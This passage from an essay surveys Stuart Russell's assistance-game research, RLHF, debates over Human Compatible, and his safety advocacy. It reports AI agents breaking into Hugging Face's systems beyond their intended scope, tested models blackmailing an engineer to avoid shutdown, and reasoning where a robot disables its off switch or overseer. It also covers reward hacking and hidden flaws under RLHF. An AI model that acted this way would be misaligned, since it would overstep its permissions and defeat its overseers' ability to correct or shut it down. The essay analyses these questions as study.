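Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also applied the idea to rewards that designers write themselves. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the robot treats the reward it receives as evidence of what its designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out the key assumption that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior in the environment where they tested the robot. The chosen reward may not be useful evidence of what they want in other environments.

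The researchers tested inverse reward design on a grid called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. She tunes its reward on a map without lava, but the robot then has to cross a map with lava. If the robot takes her reward literally, it has no good reason to avoid lava. Any value for lava would have worked equally well on the first map, so a robot using inverse reward design remains uncertain about lava's value.

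Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava, because it has nobody to ask. Suppose crossing the lava might be worth −50, 0 or +50, with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes it will walk straight across. The researchers therefore added risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to the bad possibilities, so the robot accepts a longer route to avoid a possible −50. They tested four versions of the grid. In two, the robot had a sensor reading that identified lava, and in the other two it had to work from raw observations. It avoided the lava in both settings. However, a risk-averse robot will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good.

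The full two-player game took longer to make practical. At each step, the 2016 method had to consider a plan for every possible $\theta$, so the number of options grew exponentially with the number of things a person might want. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. Their method also worked without assuming that she was rational. In the larger games they could now solve, the simulated person taught the robot, which interpreted her actions as teaching.

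These were still small problems. The largest test so far is the Minecraft building game that Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in *AssistanceZero* (2025). A player has a structure in mind, and an assistant that can't see the plan has to help build it. Most earlier work had considered only a handful of possible rewards, but this game has about $10^{400}$ possible structures, too many for any program to keep a separate probability for each. The paper's algorithm, which extends the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses a neural network to predict the person's goal and next actions, then searches ahead for helpful moves.

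The researchers trained the assistant with a program that imitated human players and tested it on structures it had not seen in training. It was more effective than an assistant trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a test with real people, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. These results partly answer Yudkowsky's 2022 objection, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, that nobody knew how to build assistance games into modern neural networks. Russell had replied then that systems like AlphaZero combine such networks with old-fashioned search, as AssistanceZero does. But helping someone build a house in Minecraft tests the assistant's usefulness, and doesn't show whether it would accept being overruled when it mattered. The goal is also still a pattern of blocks, which is much easier to define than what a person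 wants from life.

Two papers from July 2026 show the limits that remain in the theory. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, even the faster 2018 method takes too long for a robot to use while it is helping someone. The paper gives an exact solution for the special case in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly and learn good policies as they go. Over time, its algorithms approach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

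### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

AI companies adopted a different method. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on a reward learned from people's judgments, a method that became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and his co-author Dario Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI the year before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, described RLHF and the assistance game under the heading "reward learning."

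In RLHF, people look at two samples of a system's behavior and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each sample a score $r$, and researchers adjust it until the scores predict people's choices. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers sample $A$ to sample $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(r(A) - r(B))\right)}.$$

If $A$ scores one point more than $B$, the model predicts that people will choose $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time. The system then learns to produce behavior that scores highly.

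The same curve describes the noisily rational person in the off-switch game. When she decides whether to press the switch, she compares an action worth $U$ with a shutdown worth 0. Both methods assume that the designer can't write down the right reward, and they infer it from choices that people sometimes get wrong.

A robot in an assistance game keeps its probabilities over many possible rewards and goes on learning while it acts, whereas ordinary RLHF settles on one reward model and trains the system against it. By the off-switch game's argument, a machine that really did maximize that fixed reward would gain nothing by letting people correct it. The person making the comparisons also has no chance to teach in the way the paperclip example recommends. Garber and colleagues cite 2020 work by Rohin Shah and others, who argued for assistance games on these grounds. When a single policy both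 learns the reward and acts on it, the machine has a reason to ask questions whose answers would change what it does.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda, credited the assistance game with important insights but favored learning a reward model. It argued that the game left out two practical difficulties. The game replaces writing down a reward function with writing down a prior over reward functions, which may be no easier. Its best solution also tells both the robot and the person how to behave, and no company can dictate how its users behave. RLHF only needs people who can say which of two answers they like better, without a full prior or users who follow a prescribed strategy, and it fits the way engineers already train neural networks.

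OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2022 to train language models to follow instructions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes it as one of several standard methods. Others include direct preference optimization, which learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model, and Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to guide the feedback.

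RLHF's weaknesses are close to those Russell had warned about. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment in which training harder against a learned reward first improved the results and then made them worse, because the learned reward was only an approximation. When people can't see everything a system does, training on their judgments can teach it to produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws, according to a 2024 paper cited by Garber and colleagues. Related work found a version of this problem in assistance games, where the machine can have an incentive to interfere with what the person sees.

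A machine also has to act on what it has learned about people's wishes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent as writing that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The agent's output correctly described what people wanted, but the agent carried on. This could not happen in an assistance game, because the rules make the person's payoff the machine's own. The theorems assume this shared payoff, and how to train a system that has it remains an open problem.

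## The book Human Compatible and the replies to it

The center's papers were for specialists, but Russell wrote *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* for a general audience. In the book, which Viking published on 8 October 2019, he argues that AI researchers have been working from a mistaken definition of their field, and he presents the center's research as the beginning of a replacement.

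### The standard model

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), a shorter restatement of the argument, traces the definition back to Aristotle, who thought that people deliberate about means and not about ends. In this tradition, an action is rational if the person has good reason to expect it to achieve their objectives. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average value of a single quantity, utility. The founders of AI applied the same idea to machines in the 1940s and 1950s. In what Russell calls the standard model, people supply an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

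Russell thinks the definition suits people but not machines. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but a machine has only the objectives someone gave it. He would therefore judge machines by how well their actions serve our objectives rather than their own.

Today's chess programs never bribe the referee or hypnotize the opponent, because they can only choose among moves on the board. Russell told the Carnegie Council in February 2020 that smarter programs would consider such tactics, since these would improve their chances of winning. He called the standard model poor engineering because the results get worse as engineers get better at applying it.

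His example from existing products is Google's photo-labeling software, which once labeled people as gorillas. Its engineers had asked for as few mistakes as possible, and that objective treats this mistake as no worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. With about 20,000 categories of object, there are some $20{,}000^2$, or 400 million, possible confusions, and nobody has ever written down how bad each one is.

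Russell doesn't expect anyone to stop improving the machines, because too much money is at stake. He estimated in 2022 that if general-purpose AI gave everyone on Earth a respectable American standard of living, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra income would be worth

$$\frac{750 - 76}{0.05} \approx 13{,}500$$

trillion dollars today. He sets politics and economics aside to get this figure, so it is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. But a thousandth of it would still be $13.5 trillion.

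### Three principles

In place of the standard model, Russell offers three principles for people who design machines:

1. The machine has one aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start it does not know what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

Unlike Asimov's laws of robotics, Russell's principles are not rules for programmers to write into the machine. He uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behavior" to include inaction, orders, permissions, the things people make and the institutions they build.

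The second principle matters most, but only when the machine can learn more. Suppose a labeling system assigns a 95% probability to a shape in a hallway being a coat and 5% to its being a person. Calling a coat a person carries a loss of 1. Calling a person a coat carries a loss of either 1 or 100, with equal probability. If the system has no way to find out which, it may as well use the average, 50.5. The label "coat" then has an expected loss of $0.05 \times 50.5 \approx 2.5$ and the label "person" has an expected loss of 0.95, so the system chooses "person." It is still following the standard model, with an averaged objective. Russell concedes that uncertainty reduces to a fixed objective in this way when nothing can resolve it.

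Now suppose the system can ask its designer. If the answer is 1, it outputs "coat," with an expected loss of 0.05. If the answer is 100, it outputs "person," with an expected loss of 0.95. The average is 0.5, so asking reduces the expected loss by 0.45. A system with the averaged objective built in would have no reason to ask. For Russell, this flow of information from people to the machine while it runs is the main difference between the old model and the new one. He told the Carnegie Council that machine learning algorithms with this kind of uncertainty about the loss from errors did not yet exist.

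The principles also change how a machine should treat praise. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2020) illustrated this with a robot whose reward is hearing "thank you." A weak robot can earn the reward only by doing its job, but a strong one could force its owner to repeat the words at gunpoint. Under Russell's principles, the robot would treat thanks only as evidence that it had done something its owner wanted, and forced thanks are not evidence of that.

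### What Russell claims to have proved

"Provably beneficial" is a conditional claim. Russell lists three results about assistance games. On average, the robot leaves the person no worse off than she would be without it, if its starting probabilities meet certain conditions. A robot that is uncertain about her preferences has no incentive to stop her from switching it off (the off-switch result). And a robot will tend to leave alone the parts of the world whose value it doesn't know, while taking actions that give her more options. Carey's robot with the sign error does not contradict the first result, because it does not meet the conditions.

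Many problems remain unsolved. Researchers would have to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and the rest of AI without assuming that the objective is known. They would also need a realistic model of human error. When someone loses a game of chess, a machine that assumes perfect rationality will infer that the loser wanted to lose. To infer people's preferences correctly, a machine would need a model of how they think and how they break a large goal, such as writing an essay, into smaller ones.

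Choosing the robot's starting probabilities is another difficulty. Russell describes a robot with excellent evidence that a woman values paperclips at 80 cents, when she actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that possibility, no amount of evidence will teach it her real values, but if it considers every possibility, it learns only what she wanted at 12:08 on one particular morning. Russell admitted that there was "no working example" of a system that handles this, though he thought the general idea fit current machine learning. Alexander found this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring."

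People's preferences also change, and Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. He also worries that a machine could gradually change people so that they want things that are easier to provide. One of Alexander's commenters raised the same concern about the "thank you" example. Russell's approach may stop the machine from faking its own reward, but it does not obviously stop the machine from manipulating the person it is supposed to satisfy.

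Even a complete theory would leave two dangers. Someone could deliberately deploy a machine without the safeguards, and Russell says the record on malware gives little reason for optimism. People could also hand over so much of the running of their civilization to well-behaved machines that they forget how to do it themselves.

### The reasons for not worrying

In chapter 6, Russell answers people who dismiss the risk, including well-known AI researchers whose comments he lists under "Instantly Regrettable Remarks." *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article Russell drew from the book, brought the argument to the engineers who read IEEE Spectrum.

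Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people do, so by Kelly's reasoning it would also be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive because we allow them to. Russell's reply rebuts the claim that the phrase is meaningless, but it doesn't show that anyone will build a machine that is to humans as humans are to chimpanzees.

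The AI100 project, a long-running study of AI, had reported that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell compared this to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He noted that the report gave no argument for the claim. He attributed the claim to tribalism, a defensive reaction to a perceived attack on the field, but offered little evidence for that motive.

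Andrew Ng, Russell's co-author in 2000, had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The analogy supports starting early, but astronomers would know the asteroid's size and path. One of Alexander's commenters objected that the first intelligent machines will be so unlike anything we now imagine that today's safety work won't apply to them. Another commenter's reply seems a better defense of early work than the asteroid analogy. It was that if the solution is a way of designing machines, it has to exist before the design begins, because nobody will be able to add it at the end.

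Russell was more patient with people who accept the problem but expect an easy fix. He argued that a machine that means harm would hide it until nobody could switch it off, and that a sufficiently intelligent one could probably affect the world from inside a sealed box. Alexander thought Russell could have given a stronger answer about boxes. Since Russell expects people to use AI for nearly everything, Alexander thought that keeping thousands of such systems in boxes would be as impossible for society as keeping electricity in one.

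The chapter ends with a passage from Alexander's blog, in which he writes that "skeptics" and "believers" both want a few bright people to start on the preliminary work, without panic or a ban on research.

### The exchange with Yann LeCun

Around the time the book came out, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell and others replied. A LessWrong user preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

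Russell opened with a small decision problem. A robot receives a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a probability $p$ that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Its expected reward is $1 - p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The robot will therefore press the button for any $p$ above zero, although nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

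Zador questioned whether this is the best plan, given that people might retaliate. If pressing the button leads people to stop the robot with probability $q$, pressing yields $1 - q$, and the robot presses only when $q$ is smaller than $p$. LeCun's main answer was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. With a penalty $c$ for harming the person, pressing yields $1 - c$, so any penalty larger than $p$ prevents the robot from pressing.

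Both replies work for the button. But Zador remarked that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. That harms nobody, so it escapes LeCun's penalty, and the robot again expects 1. Russell pointed out that he is trying to avoid, among other things, a robot nobody can switch off. Designers could penalize forcefields too, if they thought of them. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such caveats to list.

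LeCun did not think anyone needed a complete list. He wanted objectives that people can amend when problems appear, as societies amend their laws, and he thought machines would be easier to correct than people because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun called this unremarkable, since bad side effects had emerged and the company had acted against them.

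The Facebook case fits both accounts. Its engineers chose a bad objective, as Russell says happens all the time, and they changed it, as LeCun says they can. The case doesn't show what would happen if the system could prevent the change. For that, Russell turned to fossil-fuel companies, which he described as maximizers of a fixed objective, profit. He said they foresaw global warming decades ago and outwitted everyone who tried to correct them. LeCun regarded this as a problem of law and economics that had nothing to do with AI as such.

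By the end, LeCun suggested both sides could agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives. They still disagreed about how likely anyone was to accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem and Russell was not. He also liked Russell's use of uncertainty, and warned that as systems gain power, their mistakes become more harmful and leave less time to react.

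LeCun also argued that no existing AI system was autonomous. He said that engineers trained them in advance and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could find new strategies in the real world, so the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels." This was a fair description in 2019, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that it no longer is, although Großmann's account of that episode is about finishing a task, not self-preservation.

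The AAAI panel of 2009 had discussed loss of control mainly in terms of science fiction, whereas the participants in this thread argued about reward functions, safeguards and the consequences of errors. That is good evidence that leading AI researchers could discuss Russell's version of the problem in their own terms, though not that he persuaded them, since LeCun and Zador still thought the danger remote when the thread ended.

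### Intelligence and common sense

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attacked an earlier step in the argument. She was replying in the *New York Times* to both the book and an article Russell had written for the same newspaper. She thought the whole discussion suffered from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence." In her view, a machine could not have general intelligence without common sense, values and social judgment, and these would temper what it did. She also doubted that a machine could match the flexibility of human thought and keep the speed and precision of a computer.

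David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, made a similar complaint in his review for *Nature*. One of Russell's imaginary machines removes the acid from the oceans and asphyxiates humanity in the process. Leslie saw no intelligence in this behavior, and Russell did not convince him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive.

Russell disagrees with Mitchell and Leslie partly about what "intelligence" means. Under the standard model, it is skill at achieving any given objective, so Russell's ocean machine qualifies. Mitchell and Leslie use the word for something richer. They also predict that a system able to understand people well enough to be dangerous would share enough human judgment to hold back. The OpenAI agent that described its exploit as outside the intended scope, and then carried on, counts against that prediction. One incident doesn't refute it, though,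 and Mitchell could reply that the agent was not generally intelligent.

Russell wrote in the book that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. A few months later, he told the Carnegie Council that he had heard no "pushback that holds together" against his proposed solution either. This second claim is too strong, because Carey had published a coherent objection to the off-switch result in 2017, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves conceded one in 2016. In the same interview, though, Russell said he didn't know whether his approach was the final answer.

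### The press and the older AI-risk community

Most newspaper critics liked the book. *The Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year, the *Financial Times* praised its rigor, and it made the longlist for the *Financial Times* and McKinsey business book award. James McConnachie of *The Times* found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical ones too easy. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020), a review for *Physics Today*, retells Russell's story of a World Economic Forum meeting where he guessed, off the record, that superintelligent AI might arrive in his children's lifetime, and a newspaper reported it less than two hours later.

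Alexander told his readers, who had worried about AI for years, that much of the material would be familiar. He valued the book partly because its existence was "crystallized proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about." Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had served that purpose since 2014, but Bostrom was a philosopher and his book was openly strange. Russell explained many of the same ideas using Robbie, a household robot that shops and books appointments for its owner, Harriet. Alexander could imagine his mother reading Russell's book and nodding along. He also noticed that Russell defended a weaker claim than Bostrom did, one that did not require AI to improve itself suddenly or build swarms of tiny robots.

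This supports the idea that Russell was good at making the problem respectable. But Alexander was already convinced, so he could describe how the book sounded but not whether it changed AI researchers' minds. The book is also evidence of only one famous scientist's views, and the regrettable remarks in chapter 6 came from researchers of similar standing.

Alexander was nervous about how Russell led readers to the long-term risk through present harms such as fake videos, biased algorithms and social media that radicalizes its users. He thought the evidence for several of these was poor, and cited studies which found that YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalize viewers. He asked why the public would believe the same people about superintelligence if such fears turned out to be silly. He conceded that Russell acknowledged most of the doubts, but said that only a careful reader would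 notice.

Alexander referred his readers to Yudkowsky for technical criticism of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. MIRI's disagreement was over fully updated deference. It had no reason to dispute the first half of the book, which presented a case MIRI had been making for years.

### Whose preferences

Philosophers accepted more of Russell's diagnosis than Mitchell and Leslie did, but questioned his remedy. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) quoted his definition of the problem, that people may inadvertently give machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own," and asked whose objectives "our own" are. People hold competing ideas of what is good, and someone has to decide which of them a machine will follow. They observed that most technical work deals with one person and one machine. Software that serves a court or an employer exactly as intended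 can still treat other people unfairly, and Gabriel and Ghazavi wanted researchers to work on alignment with society as well as with the user.

Russell agrees that this is unsolved. His list of difficulties includes people with evil preferences, goods that people value because others have less of them, and the comparison of one person's preferences with another's. The last is a particular problem for his third principle. Suppose Ann wants the house at 18 degrees and Ben wants it at 22. If each values the preferred temperature at 1 and the other at 0, the total is 1 either way. But Ben would make the same choices on his own if all his utilities were ten times as large, and then the total would favor 22. The machine therefore can't learn from his choices how much weight to give him against Ann, so someone has to supply a separate rule of fairness.

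### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues went further in 2024 and questioned the first principle. They described a "preferentist" approach to alignment, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means maximizing the satisfaction of preferences, and that aligning machines to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. They wanted models of how people weigh their values and reason about which preferences they ought to have.

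For example, a nurse turns down a better job in another city because her father is ill. She can give her reasons, but there may be no salary at which she would have been indifferent between going and staying. A machine that fits a utility function to her choices will produce a figure anyway. Preferences also depend on what people happen to know. Another of Alexander's commenters imagined a machine that discovers a civilization of mole people its owner has never heard of and so has no preferences about. Because the machine must not change its owner's preferences, it doesn't mention the mole people and turns them into paperclips.

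Russell has a partial answer. His "preferences" cover whole futures, so he could say that the owner already prefers futures in which nobody destroys a civilization, whether or not she has heard of this one. He also doesn't assume that people act on their preferences, as the chess example shows. He admits that upbringing, culture and propaganda shape what people want, and leaves open which of those wants a machine should respect. But the more broadly he defines "preferences", the less guidance a designer gets from the first principle, and he still needs each person's values to fit on a single scale, which the nurse's may not.

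Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, measured how common the preferentist approach had become. They read 94 papers on value alignment and scored each one against a list of questions:

| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not define or describe "values" | 79% |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% |
| Used utility maximization | 87% |
| Did not say which people's values they meant | 91% |

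Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cite at least one of four well-known works on training with human feedback. This sample was bound to contain many papers about preferences, so the figures probably overstate the pattern for alignment research as a whole. Pairs of readers agreed about 85% of the time on the preference question and slightly less often on utility maximization.

Smart and colleagues cite Russell's book among the works behind the field's reliance on economic theory, and trace the field's method partly to the 2016 paper on assistance games. The field does draw on this work, but most of the research they describe dropped Russell's second principle, since the system stops learning about people's preferences once it is trained. A choice between two answers, sometimes made by another AI model, is also far narrower than a preference over whole futures. Russell's objection to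 fixed objectives applies to much of this research.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) kept Russell's premise that nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly, but treated it as only one part of the problem. He borrowed his framework from economics, where a "principal" such as an employer delegates work to an "agent." Machines can fail people because they have the wrong objective, because one side knows things the other doesn't, or because the people affected want different things, and fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

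The center's research supports him on the second point. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, the assistant and its user have exactly the same payoff, and the best they can achieve is 7/4. If each knew what the other knew, they would run the code only when it helped and would earn $(3 + 5)/4 = 2$, so they lose 1/4 even though the objective contains no error.

LaCroix concluded that alignment is a matter of governance that engineers can't finish, and that institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. Russell similarly thinks the AI already in use needs a theory of how it fits into society, much as buildings need city planning. He treats that as separate from controlling superhuman machines, whereas LaCroix treats the two as one problem.

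## Russell's public advocacy since 2015

Russell debated LeCun and the philosophers as a fellow researcher, but he also made public demands of governments and companies. In 2014 he wanted AI researchers to treat alignment as part of their own field, and he opposed regulating basic research. By 2026 he wanted governments to keep powerful systems off the market until their makers had proved them safe.

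### Autonomous weapons

Russell first campaigned against autonomous weapons, a separate problem from value alignment. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which also funded some of his research, released an open letter at the IJCAI conference calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Russell was one of several thousand AI and robotics researchers who signed it.

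The case for such a ban does not depend on value alignment. A drone that kills exactly the people its owner wants dead is pursuing the objective it was given, and supporters of a ban object to the killing itself. LeCun also signed the letter, though he later thought the loss of control that Russell feared was a remote danger. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many researchers shared that fear.

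In 2017 Russell and the institute made *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of small drones assassinate political opponents. He presented it at a United Nations meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments were discussing autonomous weapons. Lanier had used killer drones in 2014 as an example of a danger unrelated to superhuman machines, and the film depicts no such machines.

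The campaign won publicity, but it is hard to trace any policy change to it. Governments had begun talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, a year before the letter. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a ban. Ten years after the letter, there was still no treaty against these weapons.

### The Reith Lectures

In 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series on Radio 4. His four lectures, "Living with Artificial Intelligence," covered the arrival of superhuman AI, warfare, the economy and how people might keep control of AI. The *Financial Times* headline about the lectures mentioned weapons.

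The invitation shows that the BBC thought the problem of control suitable for a national audience, at least when a well-known professor explained it. It is much weaker evidence that Russell influenced policy. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety two years later, but ChatGPT had come out in between, and ministers would have noticed it whether or not Russell had spoken on the radio.

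### The pause letter and the Senate hearing

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Russell signed another open letter from the Future of Life Institute. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. None of the leading companies paused in response.

Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The statement required no specific action from them, which probably helps explain why they signed.

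Andrew Ng criticized the pause letter, calling a moratorium a terrible idea. A group that included the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender thought the letter fed the companies' hype and distracted from people whom existing systems were already harming. Their criticism applies less to Russell than to the letter, because he had campaigned on weapons for years and often starts from present harms. Alexander had complained in 2020 that Russell relied on such harms too much.

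On 25 July 2023 Russell testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Bengio and Dario Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic. His requests included these:

- People should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
- No algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being.
- An off switch should operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
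- Companies should have to withdraw systems that break the rules.

A senator could support all of these proposals without having heard of value alignment, because they concern what a system does, which an inspector can often observe, rather than its objective. Congress did not enact them. The third describes fairly well what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face three years later.

### Proof before release

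Russell also leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before governments met there for the AI Action Summit. If the association hoped to influence the summit, it had little success. The governments produced a non-binding declaration, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

Russell's position was hardening. In *Newsweek* that January he described the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect, as "a race towards the edge of a cliff." He then signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 130,000 people have signed it. Research still had a place in his program, but as a condition for permission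 to build, because the ban could end only if scientists agreed that building superintelligence was safe.

Russell applied the same two conditions to AGI in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview he gave to Handelsblatt in Munich in January. Asked what rules he would impose on AI companies, he said they must prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. He added that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI. A flight is safe if everyone gets off unhurt, but there is no comparable moment to check a chatbot that gives a lonely man bad advice for a year.

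In February he spoke in New Delhi during the AI Impact Summit, and Mint (2026) reported a comparison with nuclear power. Russell said that European plants must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million per year. Some AI companies, he said, publicly put the risk of extinction from their technology at 10 to 20%, and engineers at those companies had told him 60 or 70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million." His figures actually give

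$$\frac{0.10}{10^{-7}} = 1 \text{ million} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{0.70}{10^{-7}} = 7 \text{ million}.$$

He may have had a stricter limit in mind, since a limit of one in 100 million would give his answer for risks of 10 to 50%. The comparison also sets a yearly limit against a risk with no stated period. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or roughly 100,000 times the nuclear limit.

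That is still an enormous gap, so the source of the probabilities matters more than the arithmetic. Nuclear engineers estimate failure rates from the records of pumps and valves and from the ways several can fail together. The extinction figures are personal opinions, and the highest come from private conversations that nobody else can check. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who was on the same panel, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years," though she too wanted people to work on the vulnerabilities before it was too late.

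Russell's demand doesn't really depend on the figures, however. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to show that the reactor is safe, and it would not get a license by pointing out that experts disagree about the risk. The harder objection is that nobody knows how to prove a large language model safe, so the rule would amount to a ban. Russell might accept a ban. He said in New Delhi that training these models on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe," and that companies could not fix this by adding safety later.

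### Second thoughts about "alignment"

In October 2026 Russell gave an interview to The Information, a technology news site, after OpenAI had decided not to release the model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. In his view, the term leads people to think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

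Russell seems to regret the word because it describes his own proposal badly. He had already given up most of what his 2014 phrase, "provably aligned with human values," suggests. The second principle in *Human Compatible* calls for a machine that is uncertain about what people want.

If no system can be perfectly aligned, a company cannot be expected to prove that its system is, which makes the demand for proof harder to interpret. The company could try to prove something narrower, and some of Russell's later suggestions are of this kind. In November 2026 he discussed open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, with Estonia's public broadcaster. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarizes his warning that within a year users might be able to strip safeguards from such models and use them to make biological weapons. Nobody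 can recall software once it has spread, so he proposed building a lock into chips during manufacture.

In ERR's interview *TI pioneer*, Russell also proposed a universal off switch for AI agents. It would use a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous system could not crack, disable or escape by copying itself. In 2016 he had wanted a robot that would let people switch it off because it was unsure what they wanted, whereas a cryptographic switch has to work whatever the robot's goals are. This is close to Carey's 2017 proposal that shutdown should depend on one small piece of verified code. Engineers could perhaps prove something about such a switch even if they could prove nothing about human values. In the same interview, Russell still recommended machines that stay uncertain about their goals.

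He also told ERR that today's methods in effect train circuits, though people stopped wiring circuits by hand once they had programming languages. Programs are harder to train because a small change usually breaks them. He wants languages robust enough to be improved gradually, and complained that researchers had found something that more or less works and were rushing ahead with it. The interviewer suggested that it must be hard to go against the market, and Russell answered that universities exist to do that.

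### Machines that imitate people

Russell's explanation of the danger changed along with his demands. In his 2016 talk for MIRI, the coffee robot resisted being switched off only because it had a fixed objective. At a summit in Delhi in November 2026, he gave another reason. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he says that until about 2020 researchers tried to build machines that choose actions likely to succeed, and that they then "started just imitating human beings." He argues that because people want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, a system trained on their writing is likely to pursue the same goals.

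This matters for Russell's remedy because the off-switch theorem requires the system and people to share a payoff. A system that has acquired the goal of surviving has an aim of its own, so it does not meet that requirement.

Russell said "we know for a fact" that AI systems have a very strong self-preservation instinct. He cited tests in which a system read the email of the engineer who was going to switch it off, found evidence of wrongdoing and blackmailed him. Russell's claim is stronger than these tests support. Researchers set up the situation, so the tests show what a system will do in it, but not whether the system wants to survive or is continuing a story as a human author might. Russell could fairly reply that the system blackmails the engineer in either case.

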